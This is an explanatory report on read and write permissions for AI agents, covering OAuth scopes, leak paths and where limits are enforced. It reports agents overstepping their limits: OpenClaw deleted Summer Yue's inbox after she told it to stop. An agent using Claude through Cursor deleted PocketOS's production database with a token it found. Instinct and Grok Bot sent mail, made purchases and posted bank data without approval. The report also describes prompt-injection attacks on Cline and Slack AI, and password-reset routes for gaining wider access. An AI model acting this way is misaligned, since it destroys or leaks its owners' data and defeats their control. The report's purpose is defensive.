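# Read-only and write permissions for AI agents: where access limits are enforced, and what happens when agents run unattended

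## How an AI agent gets access to a person's accounts

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through other software on a person's behalf. For example, an agent can open a calendar and move a meeting, while a chatbot can explain how to do it. To act this way, the agent needs access to an account, which usually belongs to the user or the user's employer. The *service* is the system behind the account that holds the data or performs the action, such as Gmail, a bank, or a cloud host. A *connector* is the link through which an agent reaches one service.

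The two basic kinds of access are read and write. *Read access* lets an agent get data from a service without changing anything in it. *Write access* lets an agent change the service's state, which includes sending messages, buying tickets and deleting files as well as editing.

### The agents on sale in late 2026

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on September 8, 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). By the time it reached Britain in November, people in the US and Canada had downloaded it 11 million times, according to The Week's *Muse*. The app first requests access to the user's mail and calendar. To work at full capacity, it also needs access to the address book, bank account and credit card. Users have some choice over what Muse can do within a service.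 For example, they can let it only read mail, or both read and send it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which can work with more than 4,000 apps, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. Anthropic released Claude Duet on October 21, according to its *Release notes* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reported that Duet is still a preview with a waiting list, open to paying subscribers in the US, and that it uses connected mail and calendars to write a daily brief. Google renamed its Gemini Spark agent Tasks and made it free in six countries, according to UA.News' *Google opens free access to Tasks AI mode*. Google has a head start on access because it already runs Gmail. Its *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) promised a connection to Gmail, Docs and Sheets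 with no setup, though the user still picks the apps.

Besides these four agents, The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* also lists Autopilot, from Microsoft, and Instinct, from a startup of the same name. SpaceXAI released a beta of Grok Bot for the workplace in August. It signs into business apps and keeps working on a cloud computer after the user has left, according to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026). OpenAI sells teams "workspace agents" that act in tools such as Slack and can run on a schedule, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*. People can also install OpenClaw, a free open-source agent from November 2025, on their own machines.

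Vendors differ most in what they let agents do with money. Muse, Duet and Tasks can all make purchases with the user's approval, but Anthropic bars Duet from trading stocks or moving money between accounts even with approval (The Indian Express, *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*).

A typical setup, used as the example in the rest of this report, is an assistant with five connectors that its owner uses for both home and work. The chat workspace belongs to the owner's employer, and the bank account belongs to the owner. The bank connector is read-only, and the other four allow reading and writing.

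| Connector | What the assistant can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Messages and attachments | Send, forward, file, delete |
| Calendar | Meetings, guests, notes | Create, move, cancel |
| Files | Documents and folders | Edit, share, delete |
| Chat | Channels and direct messages | Post, reply |
| Bank | Balances and transactions | Nothing |

### One request, from end to end

Suppose the owner types, "Move Thursday's meeting with the accountant to Friday at ten." The agent's software sends the model this sentence and a description of each tool the model may use. The model produces only text, so it cannot access the calendar directly. Instead, it writes a *tool call*, a single request to read or change something through a connector. In its first tool call, the model requests Thursday's events.

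The agent's software hands that tool call to the calendar connector. The connector attaches an *access token*, a credential that the service accepts as proof that the request is permitted, and sends the request on. The calendar service checks the token and returns the list of events, which goes back to the model as more text. The model now has the meeting's identifier and proposes a second tool call to set the meeting's start to Friday at ten. This request takes the same path, but the service now checks whether the token permits changes. If it does, the service moves the meeting and sends back a confirmation, and the model writes a reply to the owner.

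Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. MCP defines a common format for tool descriptions and tool calls, so one agent can use one company's calendar and another company's database.

A vendor can add its own check between the model's proposed action and the connector. In Muse, according to Axios, a separate system called Sentinel allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval.

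The token doesn't have to pass through the model. Anthropic keeps passwords and sign-in tokens out of Duet's direct view, and Meta does much the same with Muse. This is sensible because a model that never receives a password cannot paste it into an email. But the precaution doesn't limit what the model can request while the connector holds the token.

The token also identifies the agent as the user. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes an employee, Joe, who closes some support tickets by hand on the same afternoon that his agent closes others. The ticketing system records every change under Joe's name, so nobody can tell from the record which tickets he closed himself.

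### Consent, tokens and scopes

The agent's app usually gets the token through OAuth, an open standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. When the owner clicks "connect" for the calendar, the app sends the browser to an *authorization server*, the system that issues tokens for the service. The owner signs in there instead of in the app, then sees a consent screen that names the app and lists the permissions it requests.

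If the owner agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the app with a temporary code, which the app exchanges for an access token. To prevent anyone who intercepts the code from using it, the app creates a secret before the process starts and sends the server a value derived from it. The server then accepts the code only if it comes with the original secret.

Consent also sets the token's *scope*, the list of operations it allows. A calendar service might use one label for reading events and another for changing them, and a token can carry either or both. Under the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, the connector must send the token with every request, even within one session, and the server must verify that the token was issued specifically for that server. The server returns error 401 if the token is expired or invalid, and error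 403 if its scope is too narrow. If the owner had granted only read access to the calendar, the assistant could have found the accountant's meeting but not moved it, whatever the model wrote.

Broader access often begins with a refusal like this. The server can list the missing permissions in its response, and the connector can then take the owner back to a consent screen to request them.

Access tokens should be short-lived, so that a stolen one soon stops working. To spare the user a new consent screen each time one expires, the authorization server can also issue a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that the connector trades for new access tokens. The refresh token lets an agent keep working overnight, but it also lets the assistant change the calendar weeks after the accountant's meeting. Access that stays valid after the task it was granted for has ended is called *standing access*.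 With a refresh token, it generally lasts until somebody disconnects the app or the service revokes the token.

Users can easily mistake approval settings for scope. ChatGPT's approval settings for connected apps range from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to, for some apps, "Allow all actions". OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that these settings control only when ChatGPT asks for approval before using access the app already has. If an owner consented to reading and writing and then chose "Always ask", the connector can still write. To remove that access, the owner has to disconnect the app.

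In a company, an administrator may decide what an agent can access, rather than the user. In July 2026, Anthropic added write tools to its Microsoft 365 connector so that Claude could send mail and edit files. To enable them, an administrator of Microsoft's identity system first had to consent to the larger set of permissions, and then an administrator had to switch the tools on for the organization. Access to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, stayed read-only.

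### Other ways in

An agent can use OAuth only if the service supports it and the agent has a connector for that service. Agents access other accounts by cruder methods.

The simplest way to give an agent access is a saved password. Dots, Muse and Tasks can all sign into websites with logins the user has stored, and OpenAI and Meta both keep those passwords away from the model. But an ordinary login gives the agent the same session the person would get, with the same ability to buy, post and delete, so any read-only limit has to come from the agent's side.

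An agent can also get access through a browser that is already signed in. The site has left a marker in the browser that identifies the session, so an agent that clicks and types there can use whatever the page offers. This lets an agent operate a service that has no programming interface. Grok Bot works with such services. eWeek found that, at the bot's launch, SpaceXAI had published no specific documentation on how it handles delegated credentials, action logs or approvals.

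Programs also use API keys, which are strings that a service issues to software. These keys often stay valid until someone cancels them, and anyone who holds one can use it. OpenClaw keeps its keys, along with bot tokens and OAuth secrets, in a configuration file. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, warned that a badly configured OpenClaw control page lets outsiders read that whole file, and a cursory search found hundreds of such servers open to the internet.

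Finally, an agent can run on, or take control of, the user's own computer. It may then have access to files, installed programs and browser sessions all at once. OpenClaw is designed to run this way. Anthropic has let Claude open files, point and click on a user's computer since March 2026. OpenAI says the ChatGPT desktop app can use local files and apps, and users can link Dots to a PC. Most of the big vendors' agents run by default on a separate virtual computer in the cloud. This protects the user's computer but not their mailbox, which the agent reaches through a connector wherever it runs.

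### Least privilege, prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Least privilege* is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. The assistant's bank connector follows this rule. It can read transactions and balances, which it needs to summarize the month's spending, but it cannot make payments. OpenAI limited ChatGPT's bank link in the same way. Quartz (2026) reported that the link can read accounts at more than 12,000 institutions through the data company Plaid but cannot move money.

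The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because a general assistant has no single task that determines which permissions it needs. It also becomes more useful as it gets more access. Jesse Levey, a startup founder who tried to have Muse manage three children's activities, thought it would need texts, WhatsApp, email, calendars and "maybe like 65 different apps", according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. Alex Stamos, Meta's former security chief, has called it "totally insane" to give an agent so much personal data.

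*Prompt injection* is text planted in something an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the owner's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and models do not reliably tell them apart. In January 2026 an attacker used it against Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used an AI model to sort problem reports, which any user of the code-hosting site GitHub could file. The attacker filed one whose title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker also exploited several other flaws to get the malicious package into an official Cline update, and thousands of machines ended up with OpenClaw installed without their owners' consent.

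A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. Suppose a stranger sends the five-connector assistant's owner an email containing an instruction to send back the latest contract. The assistant has access to the owner's files, which the stranger lacks. If it complies, the file service receives a valid token with the right scope and releases the contract, and the mail service delivers it. Both services' checks work as designed, because they test whether the token permits the operation and cannot determine who wanted it done.

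### Leaks, unwanted changes and hijacking

An agent with access can cause three kinds of harm. One is a leak, in which private data reaches people who should not have it. Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, had given a Grok Bot agent read-only access to his bank accounts and connected a separate agent to his work Slack. An employee then told him that a team message contained his account balances and house-building costs. The agent had confused two chat groups with similar names, Mint reported. The leak did not involve an attack or any movement of money.

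Another is an unwanted change or deletion. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. (Axios describes the loss as files on her Mac, but Yue's own post, quoted by Krebs on Security, is about the inbox.) Unwanted changes also include purchases. Annica Benning's Instinct agent bought a bikini that she says she never approved. She explained that Instinct sends an approval link for credit card payments, but this order went through on store credit.

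The remaining harm is hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of the agent and can use its access. Prompt injection is one way to do this. The exposed OpenClaw control pages offered another, which did not require tricking the model. According to O'Reilly, an intruder could message the owner's contacts in the owner's name and extract data through the agent's existing connections, and the traffic would look normal.

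## What read-only access prevents and what it does not

Shane Mac's bank balances ended up in his company's Slack even though his agent had only read access to the bank. The read-only limit worked, but it applied only to what the agent could do at the bank.

### Defining read and write by their effect

An operation is a write if it changes anything in the service that receives it, even if it only saves a draft or changes a label. Otherwise it is a read, whatever effects it has elsewhere.

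A tool's name and the type of web request it sends suggest whether it only reads data, but they don't prove it. Programs usually fetch data with GET requests and submit changes with POST requests. But in an older copy of Google's technical description for Gmail, an app with the read-only scope can make two kinds of POST request, one to start push notifications about the mailbox and one to stop them. Both technically change something at Google, but neither touches any mail, so "read-only" is a fair but approximate name for the scope.

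Write access does not have to include read access. Gmail has a scope that lets an app send mail without being able to read any messages in the mailbox.

### Five grades of write

Some writes are much harder to undo than others. An email draft is the easiest to undo, because it stays in the owner's mailbox until somebody sends it, and the owner can delete it if it's bad.

The owner can reverse some changes, such as moving a message to the trash or relabeling it, but only if they notice in time and know what the agent changed. Gmail keeps a history of added and removed labels that an app can consult, but Google says a point in that history typically stays valid for at least a week, and in rare cases for only a few hours. Gmail permanently deletes trashed mail after 30 days. If an agent strips the labels from ten thousand messages while its owner is on vacation, the owner may not be able to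 restore them in practice.

A message to other people is harder to take back, because the owner doesn't control the recipient's copy. According to the AI Incident Database, Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, reported in August 2026 that the AI agent Instinct had sent an email from her account without asking her. The email was innocuous, but she disconnected the agent from her mail because she no longer trusted it.

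Reversing a payment usually depends on whoever received the money. An agent can also commit its owner to a cost without paying anything at the time. Mint reported that Annica Benning's Instinct agent booked a restaurant table for an evening when she already had plans, even though the agent had information about those plans. The restaurant agreed to waive the no-show fee of $50 a person, but it could have refused.

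Permanent deletion is the gravest grade, since nobody can restore the data unless another copy exists.

This order is only a rough guide to harm. Permanently deleting an old newsletter matters less than emailing a salary list to the wrong person. Banks can reverse some payments, but nobody can make a reader forget a message. One action can also belong to two grades. When the assistant moves the meeting with the accountant, the owner can move it back, but the accountant may already have received a notice and rearranged the day.

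### What Gmail's scopes allow

Google publishes the scopes that an app can request for Gmail, and the table below lists the main ones. It leaves out those for add-ons that run inside Gmail and one for administrators. Google sorts scopes into three categories, which determine how closely it vets an app before the app can use them.

| Scope | What the app can read | What the app can change | Google's category |
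|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers, but not message bodies | No mail | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | Messages, attachments, settings | No mail | Restricted |
| gmail.labels | The list of labels | Create, edit and permanently delete labels | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.insert | No mail | Add messages to the owner's own mailbox | Restricted |
| gmail.send | No mail | Send messages | Sensitive |
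| gmail.compose | Drafts | Write, overwrite and permanently delete drafts; send messages | Restricted |
| gmail.settings.basic | Settings and filters | Change settings; create and delete filters | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Messages, attachments, settings | Draft, send, label, trash and restore messages | Restricted |
| mail.google.com | Everything above | All of this for mail, plus permanent deletion of messages | Restricted |

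These scopes do not match the five grades exactly, and the biggest mismatch concerns drafts. Many owners would like an assistant that writes replies and leaves the sending to them, but every scope that lets an app create a draft also lets it send mail. An app that only drafts therefore holds a token that allows sending, and its maker could add a send button later without a broader scope. A drafts-only limit has to be enforced somewhere other than in the token.

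Gmail's scopes separate permanent deletion better, at least for messages. Only the broadest scope, mail.google.com, lets an app permanently delete a message, and Google tells developers to request it only if they need to bypass the trash. But an app with gmail.compose or gmail.modify can permanently delete a draft or replace its text, so the owner can still lose unsent work.

Unlike the grades, Google's categories seem to rank scopes mainly by how much private data they expose, and only secondarily by the damage an app could do by writing. Google classes reading the mailbox as restricted, its strictest category, and sending mail as only sensitive. An app that stores or transmits restricted data on its servers has to pass a security assessment. The lightest category, non-sensitive, includes the scope for permanently deleting every label in the account. This ranking is reasonable for an email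 provider, but an owner can't use it to judge what an agent might break.

### Claude's Gmail connector

Through its Gmail connector, Claude can search and read mail, write drafts, and send, reply to and forward messages, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Sending was added recently, and 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* called its earlier absence a notable omission. Another Anthropic help page still describes the connector as read-only and unable to create, send or modify mail. That page is almost certainly out of date, because the newer abilities appear in both the support article and the connector's list of tools. A user who relied on it would believe that Claude could not send mail from a connected mailbox.

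Anthropic's *Gmail* lists tools for moving a message or a whole thread to the trash, but none for permanently deleting mail. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* confirms that limit. The worst Claude can do to a received message through this connector is therefore to trash it, and the owner can restore the message while it is still in the trash.

Some of the connector's other tools are harder to reverse. Claude can trash a message, but the connector has no tool to restore it, so the owner has to do that in Gmail. Claude can also create a filter but has no tool to remove one, and the filter keeps sorting new mail after the conversation ends. If Claude deletes a label, Gmail removes it from every message that carried it. Someone who had filed years of client mail under that label would keep the messages but lose the record of which ones were filed there.

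Google's own Gmail connector for AI applications is set up slightly differently. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists tools for restoring trashed messages and threads, but none for deleting a label. Google tells developers to request the read-only, compose and modify scopes, plus the settings scope if the agent needs to create filters. None of the four allows permanent deletion of messages. An agent set up this way therefore has neither a tool for permanently deleting mail nor a token that would permit it. If someone added such a tool by mistake, Gmail would still refuse the request.

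By default, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards email. In the setting Anthropic calls Auto mode, Claude can do this without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organization's owners decide whether members may let Claude send email without asking.

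### Counting the ways data can leave

Read-only access prevents an agent from changing a service's data, but it does not keep that data secret. To leak data, an agent needs read access to it and a *destination*, meaning any place it can send data, such as a mailbox, a chat channel or a web address. The data and the destination can belong to different services, in which case neither service's permissions alone show that a leak is possible.

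The assistant from the previous section can read all five of its connectors: mail, calendar, files, chat and bank. If it can write only to chat, data from the other four can end up in a chat channel, which makes four leak paths. If it can also send mail, data from the calendar, files, chat and bank can leave by email, which adds four more paths for a total of eight.

If an agent can read *r* services and send data out through *w* of them, there are *w* × (*r* − 1) paths from one service to another. The assistant can read all five of its services and write to four. Its calendar invitations carry notes to outside guests, and it can share files with outsiders. It therefore has 4 × (5 − 1) = 16 paths.

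The main benefit of making the bank connector read-only is that it protects the money. It also closes four paths for data to leave, because a transfer can carry a short message to its recipient, and that message could contain data from mail, calendar, files or chat. But bank data can still leave through those same four services.

The formula also shows what the owner would gain from different changes:

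| Change to the assistant | Paths between services |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Make mail read-only | 12 |
| Disconnect the bank | 12 |
| Make everything except chat read-only | 4 |
| Make all five read-only | 0 |

Disconnecting the bank removes as many paths as making mail read-only, but the first stops the assistant from summarizing the month's spending, and the second stops it from replying to anyone. Adding a new read-only connector would create four more paths, while adding one that the assistant could also send through would create nine.

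The count is crude because it gives a path from the calendar to a shared folder the same weight as one from the bank to the whole internet. The assistant also needs some of the 16 paths to do its job. For example, it can't attach a contract to an email without moving data from files to mail. The formula also leaves out leaks within one service, such as forwarding a private email to a stranger.

It also counts each connector as one destination, although mail can go to any address and a chat workspace may have hundreds of channels. An assistant that is supposed to post to chat can still post to the wrong channel.

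### How Shane Mac's balances reached Slack

Mac, who runs XMTP Labs, had tried to keep his personal life and work separate. He named the agent with bank access "Personal CFO" and the one connected to his work Slack "Chief of Staff". Mint reported that the post listed recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance, as well as the balances and building costs.

Neither agent could have caused this leak alone. Personal CFO could read bank data but had no access to Slack, and Chief of Staff could post to Slack but had no access to the bank. The leak was possible because the agents could pass data to each other.

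Accounts of the cause differ. Mint blamed the similar chat names and quoted a follow-up post in which Mac wrote that the agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, an Austrian report that cites the technology site t3n, instead attributes the error to communication between the two bots. Mac had asked the finance bot for a monthly summary, addressed to him alone. Because one bot had the title "CFO", the other judged the executives' channel a sensible place for its report. Other executives could see the figures for about two hours.

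In *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, Niamh Ancell (2026) linked the leak to the agents' shared use of one cloud computer. In the announcement on its site, xAI presents that shared computer as a product feature.

These explanations are partly compatible. A link between the bots would explain how bank data reached an agent that could post to Slack, and confusion over names or titles would explain why the data ended up in that channel. But they conflict on whether anyone had asked for the Slack message. According to Heute, Mac said that what frightened him most was that nobody had requested it in a prompt, but in his follow-up post he blamed an ambiguous instruction.

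Mac said the Grok Bot team had told him it fixed the problem. If the fix only helps the agents tell similar names apart, data can still pass from the bank to Slack, and another misunderstanding could cause that to happen. As a precaution, Mac switched off all his personal connectors for the time being.

Mac could have prevented the leak by letting the agent read less, keeping the two agents from exchanging data, or requiring his approval before anything appeared in Slack.

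### When a read opens another account

Reading data in one system can let an agent act in another. Many websites let people sign in with a code sent by email. Suppose the five-connector assistant also has a web browser, and its owner has changed the mail connector to read-only. The assistant enters the owner's email address on a ticket site, the site emails a code, and the assistant reads it and types it in. The site then signs the assistant in with all of the owner's rights, including the right to buy.

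This was a read at Gmail, because the only change to the mailbox was the message the ticket site sent, but the agent can now write at the ticket site. The definition covers this case if it is applied to each service separately. The consent screen correctly listed permission to view email, but it gave the owner no reason to think of the ticket site.

Password resets work the same way and can expose more accounts. Rishi Bhargava, a co-founder of the identity security company Descope, warned in Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* that an agent with access to an inbox could reset the passwords for banking, shopping and other accounts. Bhargava has a commercial interest in the remedy he recommends, which is to give agents their own identities with limited permissions, but the mechanism is real. If the bank in the example would reset a password by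 email alone, the assistant could request a reset, read the link, choose a new password and sign in to the bank's website without using the read-only bank connector.

This attack works only if the agent can use the other site and the site accepts proof from the mailbox alone. A site that also requires a code from an app on the owner's phone would stop it. Engadget recommends this kind of multi-factor authentication for people who let Claude manage their mail, because a hijacked agent could pass on verification codes. A second code sent by email adds no protection, because the agent can read it too.

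Gmail's scopes give the owner little help in keeping such messages from the agent. The read-only scope covers the whole mailbox, and no scope leaves out a particular sender or kind of message. The metadata scope hides the body of every email, so it would hide most login codes, except those that a site puts in the subject line. But an assistant with only this scope would not be much use, because it could neither open messages nor search the mailbox by keyword.

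An agent can also keep data after losing access to its source. The AI Incident Database lists another Instinct episode in which the agent acted on email data that it had kept after the user revoked its access to Google. Nothing confirmed that the agent could still enter the Gmail account, and it didn't need to, because revoking a token stops new reads but doesn't delete copies already made. Anthropic keeps the data that Claude retrieves through its Google connectors with the chat in which Claude used it, so a user who wants to remove both Claude's access and the data has to disconnect the account and delete those chats.

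### When a read sends data out

An agent can disclose private data just by opening a web page. To open the page, it has to send the page's address to a web server, and the address can contain almost any text. If the address ends with the owner's bank balance, the server returns an ordinary page, and whoever runs the server can find the balance in its log. Judged by its effect on the website, the request is a read because it changes nothing there, but it still sends out the owner's bank data.

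In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor described an attack of this kind on Slack AI, an assistant that answered questions using messages in a Slack workspace. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explained how it worked. An attacker posts text containing hidden instructions. When another user later asks Slack AI for a secret key stored in Slack, the answer shows a fake error message with a link to sign in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server. The attack only required Slack AI to read messages and answer the user.

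Slack (2024) said that the attacker would have needed an account in the same workspace and that the attack worked only under very limited circumstances. It released a patch on August 20 and found no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data. The attack's last step required a person to click a link, but an agent that opens links by itself can complete that step, whether an attacker has planted the address or the agent has put private data into a search by mistake.

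Any count of leak paths therefore has to include a browser, even if the vendor describes it as read-only. A browser adds five paths to the five-connector assistant, one from each service, for a total of 21. Those five paths would remain if the owner made all five connectors read-only but left the browser on.

### ChatGPT's read-only link to bank accounts

ChatGPT's bank link through Plaid cannot move money, and it also limits what the agent can read. According to the product wording quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, but it cannot see full account numbers or make changes to the accounts.

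The rule on account numbers limits what ChatGPT can read, which reduces the chance that read access at the bank leads to a write somewhere else. Login codes in a mailbox create the same problem. Someone could use a full account number to set up a payment, for instance, while a list of last month's purchases is much harder to misuse that way. The rule does not keep balances private. If the same user also lets ChatGPT send email or post to chat, the balances can leave that way, as Mac's did.

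Reece assumed that Plaid enforces the ban on changes. The quoted wording doesn't establish this, because it describes what ChatGPT can do without identifying which component would refuse a payment request. If Plaid gives ChatGPT a credential that cannot be used for payments, no tool call can move money, whatever the model writes. If Plaid would accept a payment request and OpenAI has not given the model a tool for making one, the safety of the customer's money depends on OpenAI's software staying as it is.

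## Why a limit must be enforced outside the model

Either Plaid or OpenAI's software could enforce the ban on payments through ChatGPT's bank link. Most limits on an agent can similarly be enforced in more than one place, and the place affects whether the limit still holds when the model makes a mistake.

### Four places for one rule

Suppose the owner of the five-connector assistant wants it to sort mail but never delete any. The owner could put this rule in the model's instructions, in the program that runs the model, in a *gateway* between the agent and its services, or in the mail service itself. The program, the gateway and the service can each be an *enforcement point*, a component that can block a request whatever the model decides. The instructions can't be one, because they depend on the model to apply them.

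| Place | Information it has | Who can change the rule | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The conversation, including the reason for the task | The owner, the vendor and, in effect, anyone whose text the model reads | The model loses, misreads or overrides the rule |
| Program that runs the model | The conversation and the tool calls it handles | The vendor, the user and sometimes the agent, if it can edit the program's files | It has a bug, or does not recognize a harmful action |
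| Gateway | Requests and responses that pass through it | Its administrator | The agent reaches the service another way |
| Service | Every request it receives, with the token | The company that runs it and, within the options offered, the account's owner | Its scopes are too broad, or it accepts a credential it should refuse |

Instructions can express rules that nothing else on the list can. An owner can write, "Clear out the newsletters, but keep anything my accountant might need," which no Gmail scope can express, and a good model will make a fair attempt at it.

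The program that runs the model can check each tool call before sending it, as with Meta's Sentinel and Claude's Auto mode, but such programs have bugs. The coding tool Cursor has a Plan Mode that is supposed to limit its agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the program enforced that limit. The agent had kept running commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

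A program can also block one way of performing an action and miss another. If it blocks the "delete message" tool but lets the agent use the command line, the agent can still delete the message that way.

A gateway can enforce limits that the service doesn't offer. The assistant needs the modify scope to label mail, but that scope also lets it trash received messages, though not permanently delete them. A gateway that holds the token can pass on requests to label messages and refuse requests to trash them.

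The service has the least information about the task, but it has the advantage that every request must reach it. Its checks can still be wrong. During an attack on the cloud host Railway in October 2026, an internal system accepted a credential that Railway had meant only for building software (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026).

### The argument by premises

The case for enforcing limits outside the model rests on three premises:

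1. A model may forget an instruction, misread it or be talked out of it.
2. A rule that the model can break is a request.
3. A limit holds only where every request passes a check that the model cannot alter.

If all three are true, an owner who needs a limit to hold every time has to put it somewhere other than the instructions.

The premise that models forget and misread instructions is a claim about their behavior, so incidents can test it. The premise that an instruction is a request is closer to a definition. Instructions can still be useful, since people grant most polite requests.

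The case for enforcing limits outside the model does not assume that the model is malicious, or even unreliable by ordinary standards. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as untrusted whether it goes wrong because of an attack, an error or the ordinary pursuit of its task. The paper also points out that when a safeguard is only an instruction, the model has to apply it while reading text from outsiders, so a prompt injection that changes what the model does can also disable the safeguard.

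### The reference monitor

The idea that every request must pass a check comes from the 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defenses kept outsiders off the machine but did little against a user with a legitimate account who could run programs of their choosing.

Security specialists proposed a *reference monitor* for this problem. Each time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list might let the program read a file but not write to it. The monitor must be tamperproof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyze and test thoroughly.

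*Complete mediation* is the rule that the system must check every access to every object. It covers startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use. The system must also reliably identify the source of each request. Designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because somebody may have withdrawn the permission since.

An agent is much like the user who worried the Air Force, because it has a legitimate account and chooses which commands to run. A model guarding its own actions meets none of the three requirements. Text in an email can change its behavior, nothing forces it to consult a rule before each tool call, and nobody can test it on every input it might receive. A short program that compares each request with a list of permitted operations can come much closer to meeting all three.

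### How Summer Yue's instruction disappeared

In February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting Summer Yue's inbox, although she had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The incident is a clear test of the premise that a model may lose an instruction it was given. Willison quotes her explanation of what went wrong.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation gets too long, the agent's program replaces the older parts with a summary, which developers call *compaction*. Yue's inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

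A more obedient model would not have helped, because the instruction was gone. Testing had not exposed the problem because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The same routine had worked on that inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

Yue then tried to stop the agent through chat. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 what it was doing, telling it twice to stop, and typing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Nuclear option" that was meant to trash everything older than February 15 except a list of messages to keep. The screenshot doesn't show whether the program failed to deliver her messages in time or the model didn't act on them. Either way, her attempt to stop the agent depended on the same system that had already failed.

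The commands in the screenshot put mail in the trash, so Yue probably had time to restore it. But her task needed only read access. With a token limited to Gmail's read-only scope, OpenClaw could still have suggested what to delete, and Gmail would have rejected every request to trash a message, with or without her instruction.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, lost the company's production database, the live database its customers depend on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to April 24.

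Crane's company was using Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor for a routine job in its *staging environment*, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a credential that did not match. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at PocketOS's host, Railway.

It needed a token for that, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's company had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove web domains. But the token also worked for every other operation in Railway's programming interface, or API, including deleting volumes.

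The agent then sent a single request that named the volume and the delete operation. Railway's API checked the token, found it valid and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds. The deletion also erased the volume's backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental companies that no longer had their reservations.

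The deletion got past all four places where a rule could have blocked it. PocketOS and Cursor had both given the model written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model quoted one that prohibited destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a request to delete storage, though a sensible employee would have applied it anyway. The explanation is weak evidence of why the model acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to a question. But it does suggest that the model had the rules and that having them was not enough to prevent the deletion.

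Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, but they did not stop this one, and Crane doesn't explain why. Railway had its own server for AI agents, with a fixed set of tools, but the agent called the API directly instead. The API accepted the command because the token was valid and had unlimited scope.

Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main events, including that the agent found the token on the user's machine. But Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over everything, while Abdelwahab wrote that an owner could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, and that the one the agent found covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's sign-up flow for tokens did not make the choice obvious.

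Both men have a point. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted a production volume. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict only where a program can act, and Crane needed one that would let a program change domains and do nothing else. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that connect through OAuth.

Accounts conflict on how the agent got its access. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the agent had been doing "routine infrastructure optimisation", had received an API key for Railway and had misread a command to clean up unused resources. Crane's post mentions no such command, and both he and Railway say the agent found a token itself. Their version is more credible because both had direct knowledge and they agree on this point despite having reason to disagree.

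### Recovery, soft delete and separate backups

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. He restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On April 27 he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back.

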